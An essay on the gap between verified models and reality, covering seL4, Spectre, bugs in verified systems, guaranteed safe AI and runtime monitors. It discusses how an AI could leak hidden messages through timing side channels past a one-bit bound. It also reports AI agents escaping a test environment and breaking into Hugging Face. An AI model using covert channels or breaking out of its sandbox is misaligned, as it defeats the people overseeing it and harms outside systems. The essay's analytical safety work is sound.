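No machine is strictly isolated, but often this doesn't matter. Brakes that are 2 per cent weaker add about 80 cm to the stopping distance, which a modest margin can absorb. Margins help much less in computer security, where an adversary may be searching for any influence at all. Security researchers have also studied the isolation assumption most closely, because they often want to prove that some channel does not exist.

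### Lampson's confinement problem

In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, the computer scientist Butler Lampson (1973) considers a customer who gives private data to a program somebody else wrote, such as one that calculates the customer's taxes. Systems could already stop such a program from reading or changing the customer's other data. The confinement problem is to stop it from passing on the data it needs for its job. Unlike a miscalculation, which leaves the customer with wrong answers as evidence, a leak generally leaves no sign.

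Some of the routes on Lampson's list are obvious, such as writing the data to a file or sending a message. Others use things that nobody designed for communication. The program's owner gets a copy of the bill, so the amount charged can encode a few bits of the data. Some systems do not let one program write to a file while another is reading it, so the owner can find out whether the customer's program has a certain file open. Even the load on the machine carries information, because other programs run faster or slower depending on what the confined program is doing. This channel is noisy, but Lampson points out that a suitable code will get the information through as long as the effect is not zero.

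He considers total isolation, which forbids a confined program from calling any other program, but rejects it as impractical. He instead proposes that a trusted supervisor, the core of the operating system, should block every channel. To hide the program's load on the system, for example, the supervisor might slow the program down or generate pointless disk activity. If that takes too many resources, the customer can settle for limiting how much data leaks.

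Blocking every channel requires listing them all first. Lampson thinks their number is "surprisingly large, but certainly not infinite", and doubts that anyone will find a rigorous way to identify every channel in any system of even moderate complexity. His own list contains the possibilities he could think of, and he treats it as complete only for the sake of argument.

### What the seL4 proof covers

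Forty years later, in *seL4* (2013), Murray, Matichuk and colleagues published a machine-checked proof about a real supervisor, the seL4 kernel. A kernel is the part of an operating system that manages memory and decides which program runs. They proved that seL4 controls the flow of information between programs. The proof applies to the kernel's 8,830 lines of C code. It places programs in partitions, and a policy sets which partitions may send information to which.

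The central condition compares two machine states, s and t, that look the same to a partition p and to the scheduler, which selects the partition that runs. If the policy lets the running partition send information to p, the two states must also look the same to the running partition. The condition requires that the states reached from s and t after one step still look the same to p. Any other difference between s and t, such as another partition's secrets, has therefore not reached p. This resembles the closure assumption that equal recorded states have equal futures, but here it is a theorem about the model.

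The work uncovered real channels, including one through object deletion. In seL4, a program needs a token called a capability to use an object, and the kernel deletes the object when its last capability disappears. One partition could therefore learn from a deletion whether another partition still held a capability to the object. Murray and colleagues report that nobody had explicitly considered this channel before, although some of those involved had worked on seL4 for years. They ruled it out with a condition on how the system starts.

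They also had to make the kernel's specification more detailed. It had left open some choices that the C code made based on internal data. The security condition forbids any open choice that programs can observe, since an implementation might make it based on a secret. Removing these choices took about 23 of the project's 51 person-months.

A proof like this is good at finding channels that run through things in the model, but it cannot find one that runs through something the model leaves out. Murray and colleagues give the example of someone adapting seL4 to a processor with extra registers (small storage slots inside the processor) that the kernel neither reads nor clears when it switches partitions. One partition could leave data in those registers for the next, and the proof might still hold.

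Murray and colleagues sort their assumptions into three groups:

| Their term | Example | Where a reader finds it |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit | The timer is the only source of interrupts | In the conditions of the theorem |
| Extra-logical | The hardware behaves as the machine model prescribes | In the paper's discussion |
| Implicit | Programs can read only the registers and memory that the model gives them | In the discussion, and in the form of the model |

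The last row is an isolation assumption. The model treats each program as a function of certain registers and memory, so it cannot represent a program that receives information from anywhere else.

The project's website has a plainer list of assumptions, seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*. Devices such as network cards can write to memory without going through the processor, and the proof assumes that no such device is present or that none misbehaves, for instance by overwriting the kernel. The proof of confidentiality also assumes that the hardware model captures all relevant information channels, though the developers add, "We know this not to be the case." The proof therefore rules out leaks only through the channels in the model, which leaves out timing.

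### The processor flaws of 2018

A timing channel exists when one program can affect how long another takes. Processors keep recently used data in caches, which are small, fast memories, and programs that share a cache affect each other's speed. Sison (2026) explains in *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification* that kernel models miss this because the traditional interface between hardware and software specifies what each instruction does but not how fast, and leaves out caches. Two machines with the same registers and memory but different cache contents therefore count as being in the same state. Murray and colleagues wrote in 2013 that timing channels through shared caches "certainly exist" in seL4.

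In 2018, researchers disclosed a family of processor flaws that made these channels much more worrying. To save time, fast processors guess which instructions will come next and carry them out in advance. If the guess is wrong, the processor discards the results and restores its registers, but not its caches, so a wrong guess can leave a trace that affects timing. *Spectre Attacks* (2018) reports that people had assumed wrongly guessed instructions had no security implications because the processor undoes them.

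The 2013 theorem still holds, since the flaws exploit a kind of channel that it excluded. In *Time Protection*, a 2020 talk, Gernot Heiser, one of the researchers behind seL4's timing work, says that timing channels were a "known unknown" for decades, while the guessing was an "unknown unknown" until recently. The 2013 exclusion covered all fine-grained timing behaviour of the hardware, so it included the guessing even though its writers probably did not have that in mind. An exclusion that listed only the timing channels known in 2013 would have missed it.

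However, nobody could tell from the exclusion how much it would come to matter. Before 2018, someone who trusted all the programs on a machine could reasonably have ignored it, because a covert channel needs a program that leaks information deliberately. The research group, Trustworthy Systems, notes on its *Time Protection* project page that Spectre can make even supposedly trustworthy code leak information. The remedy also proved harder than it looked. Murray and colleagues had called strategies such as emptying the caches at every switch "obvious", though they doubted that ordinary hardware could ever rule out timing channels completely. According to Sison, later tests found that common processors had no instruction for resetting many of the relevant parts, which made some of the channels impossible to close.

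### Adding timing to the proof

The same group is now trying to extend seL4's proofs to timing channels. Its approach requires hardware that allows everything affecting timing to be either divided between partitions or reset by the kernel when it switches partitions. After a reset, the kernel waits until a fixed time so that the length of the reset reveals nothing. Researchers at ETH Zurich have built an experimental processor with an instruction for the reset.

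The proof does not need to model time if it shows that the kernel touches only memory addresses in the current partition and assumes that the hardware does the rest. The team first planned to add a record of the touched addresses to the state. *Where are we with Time Protection?* (Sison, 2026) reported in September that this record changes in more than 125 places, and that many existing proofs rely on nothing changing there. Even after some repairs, more than 685 breakages remained in the proofs about the kernel's specification alone, presumably because an operation that only reads memory used to leave the modelled state unchanged.

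The team has since switched to a fixed set of permitted addresses and is still proving that the kernel's references never point outside it. Even when that proof is complete, the guarantee will depend on the hardware treating everything that affects timing in one of the two ways.

### Sixteen bugs in verified systems

The seL4 developers acknowledged their missing channel. To find out what goes wrong in verified software more generally, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues spent more than eight months looking for bugs in IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three systems with machine-checked proofs that each run on several servers (*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, 2017). Their verified code relies on a thin layer of mostly unverified code, the shim layer, which calls the operating system to send packets and write to disks. The proofs assume that this layer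 behaves in certain ways.

| Where the bug was | Number | An example |
|---|---|---|
| Shim layer | 11 | A server mistakes part of a request for the whole and crashes |
| Verification tools | 3 | A tool reports success although the prover has crashed |
| Specifications | 2 | A check tests the wrong variable, so it always passes |
| Verified protocols | 0 | |

One of the shim bugs was in Chapar, which stores named values and keeps a copy on every server. Chapar is designed to provide causal consistency, which roughly means that anyone who can see an effect can also see its cause. If one client writes a request and another reads it and writes a reply, nobody should find the reply without the request.

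Fonseca and colleagues broke this promise with a single duplicated packet. Client A writes "NA" under the name `key` and then replaces it with "Request". Client B reads "Request" and writes "Reply" under the name `key-effect`. Client C uses a third server, which receives these updates over the network:

| What arrives at C's server | `key` | `key-effect` |
|---|---|---|
| A's first update | NA | (empty) |
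| A's second update | Request | (empty) |
| B's update | Request | Reply |
| A's first update again | NA | Reply |

C now sees the reply but not the request. As a safeguard, each update carries a list of the updates it depends on, and the server applies it only after applying all of those. This stops the server from applying an update too early, but it doesn't block an old update, because the server has already applied everything that update depends on. The server therefore applies the old update a second time and overwrites the newer value.

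The algorithm assumes a reliable network. MIT's lecture notes *Study of correctness of verified systems* point out that the algorithm's proof assumes there are no duplicates. But Chapar's shim layer used UDP, a simple protocol that can lose or duplicate packets. A duplicate packet can therefore change a stored value on the real network, although in the model only a client's write can do so.

Chapar's developers replied, correctly, that consistency is guaranteed if the communication properties in their model hold. They had stated those properties explicitly, but the shim layer did not provide them. Even explicit assumptions have to be checked, although they are easier to check than implicit ones.

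A bug in Verdi arose through memory use, a causal channel missing from the model. When a server falls behind, the leading server lists the entries the other has missed. The verified function that builds the list calls itself once for each entry, and each call uses a little stack memory. If the server was more than 500,000 requests behind, the leader ran out of stack memory and crashed. The function is mathematically correct, but the proof did not cover its memory use. Fonseca and colleagues warn that a recovering server could crash all the others this way, one after another.

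None of this means the proofs were useless. Fonseca and colleagues looked specifically for errors in the verified protocols and found none, while users of four comparable unverified systems had reported 12 protocol bugs within a year. They caution against comparing the totals, because the unverified systems are much larger and have far more users. IronFleet, which had the fewest unverified components, had no shim bugs. For instance, its developers had proved that every message fits into a packet, whereas oversized messages caused bugs in Verdi and Chapar.

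The sample is small and not random. All three systems were research prototypes, and Verdi alone accounts for 8 of the 11 shim bugs. Fonseca and colleagues excluded bugs in the operating system and the hardware, so the study can't show that such bugs are rare. The developers of IronFleet dispute one of the two specification bugs, and the three bugs in verification tools have nothing to do with missing channels. Even if the 16 bugs were a random sample, finding no protocol bugs among them would be compatible with a true share of up to about 17 per cent. The study is therefore good evidence that verified systems can fail at the edge of the model, but weak evidence of how often they do.

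### A restaurant's payment system

In a more recent audit, *Can Code Specify a System Precisely Enough to Formally Verify It?*, Dubray (2026) found a similar pattern in the system he had built for his own restaurant, which handles real payments every day. The system has to keep the register, the card terminal and the payment processor in agreement. The register has no direct connection to the terminal, so it gets the terminal's results by querying the processor every two seconds.

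The audit used a two-part model. A core of 157 lines describes how the register moves between its nine states. An environment model of 373 lines describes everything else, including customers, staff, lost messages and the code that recovers from failures. A program called TLC explored every state that the combined model can reach.

TLC found no violations when the environment model allowed only ordinary problems, such as lost messages and customers who tap their card just as staff cancel. The environment model also had a switch for each of five further possibilities. When Dubray turned on any one of them, TLC found a violation within six to nine steps. The core was the same each time, so the difference in results came entirely from what the environment model allowed to happen.

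The most serious violation starts when a staff member cancels a payment before the register's request to create it has reached the processing company, so the company has no payment to cancel yet. The request then arrives, the terminal prompts the customer for a card, and the customer pays. The register shows the payment as cancelled and keeps no record that would let the recovery code find the charge.

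Dubray found seven such gaps, all in the failure-handling code, which the audit had modelled as part of the environment. The model's core reproduced all 101 recorded steps of the real software exactly. The environment model had no comparable check and rested on references to the source code and on three gaps that the audit reproduced by running the software.

Those runs used an emulator, a program that imitates the processing company, and the emulator got one of the company's replies wrong. If the register sends the same request twice, the company replies with an error that identifies the existing payment. The register's code looked for the identifier in one part of the reply, and the emulator put it there. When Dubray created a payment on the company's real test service and sent the same request again, the identifier was in a different part of the reply. As a result, much of the code for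 recovering from duplicate requests could never run. Testing against the emulator could not have revealed this, because the code and the emulator contained the same mistake.

Dubray then went through the messages and asked whether each one could get lost, arrive twice, return out-of-date information or produce an error, and whether the software could crash between any two steps. This found three more possibilities to model, including a retried payment that could charge the customer twice. A list like this, like Lampson's, is only as complete as its headings, but working through one finds more than waiting for examples to come to mind.

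The audit covers one system, and the system's owner carried it out with AI models from the same family that had written the code. The core was also unusually easy to check, because the source code contains an explicit table of its transitions. In software without such a table, an audit might find more of the gaps in the core.

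## Can a conservative model with monitoring make up for what it omits?

Dubray tried to list everything that could go wrong. Another strategy is to leave the causes unnamed and model a wide enough range of behaviour to cover their effects. For example, if nobody knows how well the brakes will grip, the model can include both good and bad grip, and the proof must then hold for both.

Proponents of guaranteed safe AI use this strategy to answer critics who think the world is too complicated to model. Dalrymple and colleagues require a world model to include every future effect that matters to the safety specification and, if feasible, to overapproximate these effects conservatively. An online essay, *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, distinguishes accuracy from exactness. A model that gives a temperature only as "less than 50" is inexact but accurate as long as the temperature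 stays below 50, and accuracy matters more for a safety guarantee. The essay also proposes a monitor that compares the model's predictions with what happens and switches to a cautious backup if they differ.

### How safety carries over

To define a sound overapproximation precisely, we first have to say which model states match which real situations. In the braking example, the state (40, 20) matches every real situation in which the vehicle is 40 m from the wall at 20 m/s, whatever the weather. The model is a sound overapproximation if it meets these conditions:

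1. Every situation in which the real system can start matches some starting state of the model.
2. If a real situation w can turn into w′, and the model state s matches w, then the model allows a step from s to some state s′ that matches w′.
3. A real crash matches only model states that count as crashes.

For any real run, the model has a starting state that matches the start of the run, and it can then match the run step by step. If the real run ended in a crash, the model's last state would match that crash and so count as a crash too. A proof that the model never reaches a crash therefore shows that no real run can end in one.

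The original braking model fails the second condition on a wet road, where the vehicle slows at 3 m/s² and the model allows only 5 m/s². Suppose the modeller instead lets the deceleration vary from moment to moment within the range 3 to 5 m/s². The safe distance is now v²/(2 × 3), or 66.7 m at 20 m/s, and the spare distance is d − v²/6. While the vehicle slows at rate a, d shrinks at rate v and v²/6 shrinks at rate va/3. Since a is at least 3, the spare distance never falls. This proof covers a road that is dry for the first 20 m and wet after that, which no single value of b could describe.

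The argument works only for requirements that people can check one run at a time. Dalrymple and colleagues also want to allow "hyperproperties", which compare several runs, such as confidentiality. Suppose a program always prints a secret bit, and its model lets it print 0 or 1 regardless of the secret. The model allows everything the program does, but it misses the leak, because in the model both outputs are possible for either secret. This is why the seL4 team had to remove such open choices from its specification.

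### The price of vagueness

A more permissive model is more likely to be sound, but it also proves less:

| Lowest deceleration the model allows | Safe distance at 20 m/s |
|---|---|
| 5 m/s² | 40 m |
| 3 m/s² | 66.7 m |
| 1 m/s² (roughly, ice) | 200 m |
| 0.1 m/s² | 2,000 m |
| 0 | none |

If the deceleration may be zero, the model lets the vehicle continue at 20 m/s until it reaches the wall, however far away that is. Such a model is sound, but it can only be used to show that a parked vehicle is safe. Even with the modest range of 3 to 5 m/s², the vehicle stops almost 27 m farther from the wall than it needs to on a dry road.

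*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* accepts a similar drawback in a biological example. It argues that we can guarantee a virus cannot infect people by comparing every protein of the virus with every protein on the surface of human cells and checking whether any pair could let the virus in, without simulating a human body. This test would also reject some helpful gene therapies.

The trade-off is harsher when the model includes people. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest giving each person a set of possible behaviours and having the verifier check that the specification holds for every behaviour in the set. But if a pedestrian in the model may step in front of the vehicle at any moment, no moving vehicle can be proved safe. The modeller therefore has to exclude some behaviours, and each exclusion is an assumption about people. The essay acknowledges that the approach suits electrical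 grids and supply chains better than chatbots or problems that depend on what individuals do.

### Which omissions the freedom covers

The main advantage of a wide range is that it can cover causes nobody has identified. The range from 3 to 5 m/s² covers rain, worn tyres and unidentified causes, provided they affect the vehicle only through its deceleration and keep the deceleration within the range. Engineers then need evidence that the range is wide enough, which they can get from brake tests and accident records, but they don't need a theory of each cause.

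That evidence can still mislead. A 10 per cent downhill slope reduces the deceleration by about 1 m/s². On a dry road this leaves about 4 m/s², which is within the range even though the model has no slopes. On the wet road it leaves about 2 m/s², which is below the range, and the vehicle needs 100 m to stop. Engineers who tested slopes only on dry days and wet roads only on level ground would have found nothing wrong with the range.

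Widening a range can't make up for some omissions, because nondeterminism only varies the values of variables that the model already has. A person standing between the vehicle and the wall changes neither d nor v. A wider range makes the vehicle brake earlier, which might happen to save the person, but the theorem still only rules out hitting the wall.

The debate itself includes an example. Critics worry that an intelligent AI could hide messages or dangerous effects in the solutions it proposes. The essay's remedy is to require a proof that a solution is unique as well as correct. The AI can then only give that solution or decline to answer, so it conveys at most one bit of information. A reader points out in the comments that the AI might also convey information through the time it takes to answer or the energy it uses. The one-bit bound covers only the content of the answer, not the kind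 of channel Lampson described in 1973.

The second condition for soundness raises a separate problem, because proving that the model matches every real step requires a mathematical description of the real steps. In the formal definition that Dalrymple and colleagues use, a sound abstraction connects a coarse description of how a system changes to a more detailed one, which is also a model with its own omissions. They suggest that the most ambitious world models could end this regress at the laws of physics, which are extremely accurate in many domains, if the specification also requires the system to stay within those domains. But they acknowledge that even perfect physics would not settle whether a molecule is toxic, because that depends on facts about human cells that nobody can deduce from physical laws.

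### A chance of error at every step

Dalrymple and colleagues also propose a way to account for the remaining doubt. Suppose an AI system provably meets its specification relative to a world model, and the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps. The system should then meet the specification in the real world with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

This follows from multiplying the chances that the model is right at each step, given that it was right at every earlier one. With ε = 0.001 and n = 1,000, the result is about 0.37. A controller that acts ten times a second takes 1,000 steps in 100 seconds. A 99 per cent guarantee over the same period requires an ε of about 1 in 100,000, and even then the guarantee falls to about 70 per cent after an hour.

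The actual chance of staying safe may be much higher, because many modelling errors do no harm. But multiplying the per-step probabilities is valid only if ε bounds the chance of error at each step given no earlier errors. If ε bounds only the overall chance of error at each step, the guarantee is 1 − nε, which is zero in this example.

A model's track record can be used to estimate ε, but only for conditions like those in which the record was collected. If a model makes 3,000 independent predictions without an error, we can be 95 per cent confident that ε is at most 0.001. A vehicle that checks its position ten times a second makes 3,000 predictions in five minutes, but predictions on one stretch of dry road are far from independent and are no evidence about ice. Yu's survey *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) warns against inferring a world model's safety from its predictive accuracy alone.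 Dalrymple and colleagues themselves tell readers to assume that conditions will shift after deployment, partly because powerful AI will create new situations.

The error rate also depends on what the AI does. Suppose a model is right about 999 roads out of 1,000 but wrongly rates one icy lane as the fastest. Engineers who test it on randomly chosen roads will find an ε of 0.001, but a planner that always takes the top-rated road will choose the icy lane every time.

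*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives a general version of this problem. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and the paper calls a model exploitable if one policy scores higher than another in the model but lower in the real world. It proves that this is essentially unavoidable for large sets of policies, unless the model ranks them all correctly or scores them all the same. These results concern rankings rather than safety proofs, and a reversed ranking may do little harm. The paper also derives a horizon within which a planner can avoid a relaxed version of the problem. Still, the results give good reason to distrust an ε measured under one policy when the AI has since chosen another by optimising against the model.

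Shorter horizons give stronger guarantees. If ε = 0.001, the guarantee over ten steps is 99 per cent. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest deploying a system for a limited time, then shutting it down or moving it to a safe mode unless somebody verifies it again. But a short horizon does not show that ε is really 0.001.

### The dispute over world models

Andrew Dickson, a critic quoted in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, objects that proofs will only ever be about "severely simplified, approximate and uncertain representations" of the world. Dickson points to the Perseverance lander, which reached Mars with verified software. The guarantee covered only whether the software would run as designed, not the landing itself. Dickson also argues that a world model would need detailed and complete data about the starting conditions.

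The essay answers the point about data well. A model with ranges does not need exact data, unlike a model that predicts one exact future. The data only has to show that the vehicle is at least 66.7 m from the wall, so a reading of 67.7 m is enough if the distance sensor is accurate to 1 m. The essay accepts that there is a gap between model and world but disputes how much it matters.

Dickson would find rough estimates of failure rates more reasonable than proofs that nothing can fail. The essay calls this a false choice, because a proof can also show that the chance of some event is at most 1 per cent. That is correct, but the 1 per cent limit would still apply only to the model.

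Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a software-testing library with about a million users, argues similarly in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that a world model only moves the problem, because somebody then has to show that the model matches the world. Hatfield-Dodds would rather people did threat modelling directly, by asking what they are worried about and why it would or wouldn't happen. In the comments on the essay, Hatfield-Dodds calls the claim that sound overapproximations can be feasible without being empty "risible".

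The objection is too sweeping for simple machines. The model with a deceleration of 3 to 5 m/s² is sound for collisions with the wall if the brakes stay within that range. Moving the problem into an assumption can also be progress, because engineers can test "the brakes always deliver at least 3 m/s²" more easily than "the vehicle is safe". Threat modelling has the same weakness as a state space, since people can only list the threats they think of. The objection is much stronger for AI systems that talk to people, and the essay itself does not expect the approach to produce safe chatbots.

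Steve Omohundro, a co-author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, offers a different answer in the comments, which is to design systems so that the model needs less of the world. Omohundro and Max Tegmark had proposed proofs of safety for DNA synthesis machines. Hatfield-Dodds took this to mean proving that a sequence is harmless to humans, and said it would require a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Omohundro replies that the machine would only have to check each sequence against a list approved by, for instance, a biosafety board. A proof that the machine follows the list needs no biology, although it does need a model of how somebody might tamper with the machine. The biological judgement goes into the list, and the proof cannot correct the board's mistakes. (Dalrymple and colleagues describe a more ambitious version, in which an AI system verifies the risk of each sequence using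 a model of how molecular structure relates to disease.)

### Checking the model while the machine runs

Hatfield-Dodds likes the idea of monitoring but says it would be pointless if there really were a guarantee. That would be true of an unconditional guarantee, but if the guarantee depends on a model, a monitor is useful for checking whether the machine is still behaving as the model allows.

*ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) describes a method for building such monitors. The machine measures its state variables at regular intervals, and after each measurement the monitor checks whether the model allows a step from the previous values to the new ones. Searching through the model's possible runs would take too long, so a theorem prover derives an arithmetical formula beforehand and proves that whenever the formula is true, the model allows the step. The machine then only has to evaluate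 the formula with the measured values.

For the vehicle, suppose the brakes are fully on and the deceleration is constant between two readings, (d, v) and (d⁺, v⁺), taken t seconds apart. The monitor checks that

3t ≤ v − v⁺ ≤ 5t and d − d⁺ = (v + v⁺)t/2

with some allowance for sensor error. In 0.1 s the vehicle should lose between 0.3 and 0.5 m/s. If it loses only 0.2 m/s, something outside the model is affecting it, and the monitor can react without identifying the cause.

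It might seem simpler to monitor the safety requirement itself, but by the time d is negative the vehicle has already hit the wall. Mitsch and Platzer (2018), in *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems*, point out that a program can often stop and recover from an error, whereas a physical system cannot go back in time. ModelPlex therefore uses three monitors:

| Monitor | What it checks | What happens if the check fails |
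|---|---|---|
| Model monitor | Whether the model allows the step that has just happened | A fallback action starts, because the proof may no longer apply |
| Controller monitor | Whether the verified controller would allow the next command | A safe command replaces it before it takes effect |
| Prediction monitor | Whether the machine will stay safe until the next check even if its motion departs from the model by a set amount | The fallback controller takes over |

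The controller monitor is the most reliable of these monitors because it can stop a bad command before it is carried out, so it is useful for an AI controller that nobody can verify. Unexpected physical behavior is harder to handle, since the model monitor detects it only after it has begun. Mitsch and Platzer can guarantee that the fallback keeps the machine safe only if there is a known limit on how far the real motion departs from the model. Monitoring therefore needs the same kind of bound as the conservative model.

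The same is true of the "black-box simplex" design that the essay recommends. An advanced controller runs the system, and a simple backup takes over if the system is about to leave the region from which the backup can recover. People then have to verify the advanced controller only a couple of steps ahead. For the vehicle, the backup is full braking, and the recoverable region is roughly d ≥ v²/6. On ice the real region is much smaller, so the backup would take over too late.

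### Late and silent failures

Suppose the vehicle starts braking 66.7 m from the wall and the road is icy, so it slows at only 1 m/s². The monitor detects the problem within a tenth of a second, but the brakes are already fully on, and the vehicle hits the wall at about 16 m/s. If the vehicle had briefly tested its brakes 250 m from the wall, the monitor would have detected the ice while the vehicle still had the 200 m it needed to stop. A monitor can therefore make up for an omitted cause if the cause disturbs a measured quantity early enough and the fallback still works.

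A conservative model can make the monitor less sensitive. Suppose the shuttle whose brakes weaken by 2 per cent with each stop starts braking 66.7 m from the wall. A monitor set to accept only 5 m/s² could detect the change at the second stop, when the deceleration is 4.9 m/s². A monitor that accepts anything from 3 to 5 m/s² raises no alarm for 26 stops, the last of which ends about 40 cm from the wall. At the 27th stop the deceleration falls just below 3 m/s², and the shuttle hits the wall at 2.4 m/s. An engineer who plotted the stops would have seen the trend, but the monitor only checks whether the model allows each step.

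Mitsch and Platzer (2018) study a related weakness caused by inaccurate sensors. In one of their examples, one aircraft measures another's speed, which the model takes to be constant. If each measurement can be off by Δ, two successive readings may differ by 2Δ without raising an alarm. Over n steps, the real speed can drift by as much as 2Δ(n + 1). With a true speed of 0.5 and Δ = 0.1, that comes to 2.2 after ten steps, more than four times the true speed. They address this by tracking which speeds are compatible with all the readings so far, so that a slow drift eventually contradicts the earlier readings. This would not work for the shuttle, because its model allows the deceleration to change.

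The remedy also assumes that no sensor exceeds its stated error. Suppose the vehicle knows where it started and calculates both its speed and the distance it has covered from the rotation of its wheels. If somebody fits tyres that are 5 per cent larger, both values come out too low by the same proportion. They still agree, so the monitor detects no error. After a kilometre, the vehicle is 48 m closer to the wall than the software calculates. A radar sensor would reveal the discrepancy because it doesn't depend on the tyres.

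Other harms never appear in the measured variables. Mitsch and Platzer (2016) prove that their monitors remain correct if quantities outside the model change in any way, provided the safety requirement doesn't mention them. A water tank's temperature, for example, can vary without affecting the guarantee that the tank never overflows. But the result also means that the vehicle can pass every check while a car behind runs into it. A monitor for seL4 that compared only registers and memory would likewise miss a leak through the processor's caches.

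Monitors for learned world models have similar limits. *When World Models Lie* (2026) proposes estimating a model's prediction error from live observations and using it to correct the model's safety estimates, which may otherwise be overconfident in just those situations where the model is wrong. The method can respond to unexpected events that show up in the observations. But its safety classifier is trained on examples already labelled safe or unsafe, so it may well miss a kind of harm absent from those examples.

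### Revising the model after deployment

Alarms are also evidence about the model, and Mitsch and Platzer (2016) advise revising it when violations are frequent. For example, a monitor built from the 2005 model of the Wi-Fi handshake would have raised an alarm whenever a phone processed message 3 again. The many resulting alarms might have led researchers to the missing behaviour long before 2017.

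Krentsel and colleagues think that nobody can, in general, certify that the model gap is closed, so they want to keep narrowing it by making this kind of revision a permanent part of software development. Testing the system in the real world does not avoid the problem, because many of the relevant conditions are too rare, expensive or dangerous to test, and some do not exist yet. Deployment can also change how people behave. When a system misbehaves, its developers would preserve the evidence and work out whether to change the program, the requirements, the model, the evaluation or a safeguard. They would then verify the system again and redeploy it gradually.

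Krentsel and colleagues also propose a separate monitor for each important assumption. They caution that monitors derived from a flawed model may have the same omissions, so operators should review the monitors and add independent measurements, like the radar in the tyre example.

One case that Krentsel and colleagues discuss is a July 2026 incident in which AI agents taking a cybersecurity test at OpenAI escaped from their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The evaluators had assumed that the environment was isolated, but it had a route to the internet. In a separate review of 141,006 test runs, Anthropic found three in which its Claude models had reached real systems through a misconfigured environment. The models had been told that they had no internet access, and treated the real systems as part of the exercise. Krentsel and colleagues recommend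 testing the isolation beforehand, blocking outgoing connections by default, and requiring agents to stop and alert someone when the environment contradicts what they were told.

This approach works only if failures are small enough to learn from, which is why Krentsel and colleagues want to release software to a small group of users first. But a small group reveals only common problems. Suppose a company plans a fleet of 10,000 vehicles and first runs 100 of them for a month. If an omitted cause leads to one crash per 1,000 vehicle-years, the chance of such a crash during the trial is less than 1 per cent. The full fleet would have about ten a year.

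## Where do these choices sit in an AI world model?

Before anyone can revise a faulty model, somebody has to find the choice that was wrong. How hard that is depends on how people built the model. An AI system's world model can be a set of equations that people wrote, a program that a language model wrote, or a neural network trained on recordings. All of these contain the same four kinds of choice, but in different places:

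| Choice | Hand-written equations or diagram | Program written by a language model | Learned neural simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| State variables | Symbols such as d and v | Fields of a record or class | What the sensors record, and the size of the internal state |
| Discretisation | The values each symbol can take | Data types and units | Image resolution, rounding inside the network |
| Time | The role of t, delay terms | The update loop | Frame rate, memory length |
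| Causal channels | Terms and arrows | Inputs and branches of the update rules | The action set and the training data |

### Equations and diagrams

The braking model is hand-written and fits on a page. Engineers can also draw such a model as a causal diagram, with a dot for each variable and an arrow for each direct influence. Suppose a diagram of the vehicle includes brake temperature but has no arrow to it from the brake pedal. The missing arrow means that braking doesn't directly heat the brakes, which any mechanic would dispute. If the diagram leaves out temperature altogether, it contains no such claim for the mechanic to dispute.

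Dalrymple and colleagues expect hand-written models to give the best understanding of what a model assumes and where it applies. Engineers already use them for aircraft controllers and self-driving cars. But it may be impossible to write an accurate enough model of the world economy or a sensitive ecosystem by hand, so Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that AI systems should do much of the modelling, for example by writing the model as a program.

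### Programs written by language models

Programs of this kind already exist for games and simulated workplaces. In *EnvScaler* (2026), a language model lists what an environment's state should contain, turns the list into the attributes of a Python class, and then writes the operations that change them. *CASSANDRA* (2026) keeps separate functions for the effects of actions, the conditions under which an action is allowed, and changes that come with time, such as paying fixed salaries. An auditor can check how such a model treats time by reading the last group of functions.

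The most important choice is sometimes outside the code, however. In *PoE-World*, Piriyakulkij, Liang and colleagues (2025) had a language model write hundreds of small programs for the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge. One program might encode the rule that a player who touches a skull dies. The system combines the programs' predictions and gives more weight to programs that fit the recorded play. It built a model from a demonstration of less than a minute, and a planner using that model collected the game's first key, which none of the other methods tested managed.

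The models can run to more than 4,000 lines, but their state variables come from a separate object detector, which turns each frame into a list of objects with a position, size and velocity for each. The detector was unreliable, so the researchers had to patch it by hand for each game. If it misses a kind of object, no rule can refer to that object, and someone could read the whole model without learning why.

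Piriyakulkij and colleagues also assume that, given everything recorded so far, each feature of the next state varies independently of the others. This keeps the calculation manageable but rules out hidden common causes. Suppose two vehicles approach a stretch of road that is icy one time in ten, and neither can stop on ice. If nothing recorded so far reveals the ice, the model gives each vehicle a 10 per cent chance of failing to stop, and so puts the chance that both fail at 1 per cent. The true chance that both fail is 10 per cent. Inspecting the rules one by one would not reveal the assumption, because it is in the formula that combines them.

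*Schema* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) leaves the choice of state variables to the language model as well. The system checks the program by replaying every past interaction, plans inside the program, and stops as soon as a prediction fails. With Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, it scored 99.2 per cent on the 25 public games of ARC-AGI-3, a test of learning unfamiliar games. The same model with ordinary coding tools scored 58.7 per cent.

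One of those games has refuelling stations that each work only once. When Zeng and colleagues switched off the check during play, the agent assumed that the stations were reusable. It carried on for 42 actions after its first wrong prediction, returned to a spent station and ran out of energy. The agent needed a variable for whether a station is spent, but programs with and without that variable both fit a history in which no station has been visited twice. With the check on, the agent can discover the omission and repair the program, which is fine in a game where losing does little harm.

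### A model that passes every test

A world model can match recorded play perfectly even when it is missing a rule. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (Aguilar Martín, 2026) adds a tie-breaking rule to a small board game. The rule decides 2.5 per cent of games between random players but about half of the games between competent ones. A program without the rule can correctly predict every move in a sample of random games. A planner using such a program won 40.4 per cent of its games against an opponent with the true rules, compared with 49.5 per cent when both sides had the true rules.

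If a fraction q of random games triggers a rule, the chance that N independent games all miss it is

(1 − q)ᴺ

For q = 0.025, this is 60 per cent with 20 games and 8 per cent with 100. More testing therefore helps a good deal with this rule, but much less with one that matters once in a million games. The language models in these experiments translated the rules they were given into code and did not infer the missing one, whatever examples of it they received. But Aguilar Martín designed the game to expose this weakness, and found no such gap in small games with complete rules. *Schema*'s results also suggest that newer models with better tools can infer a lot from experience.

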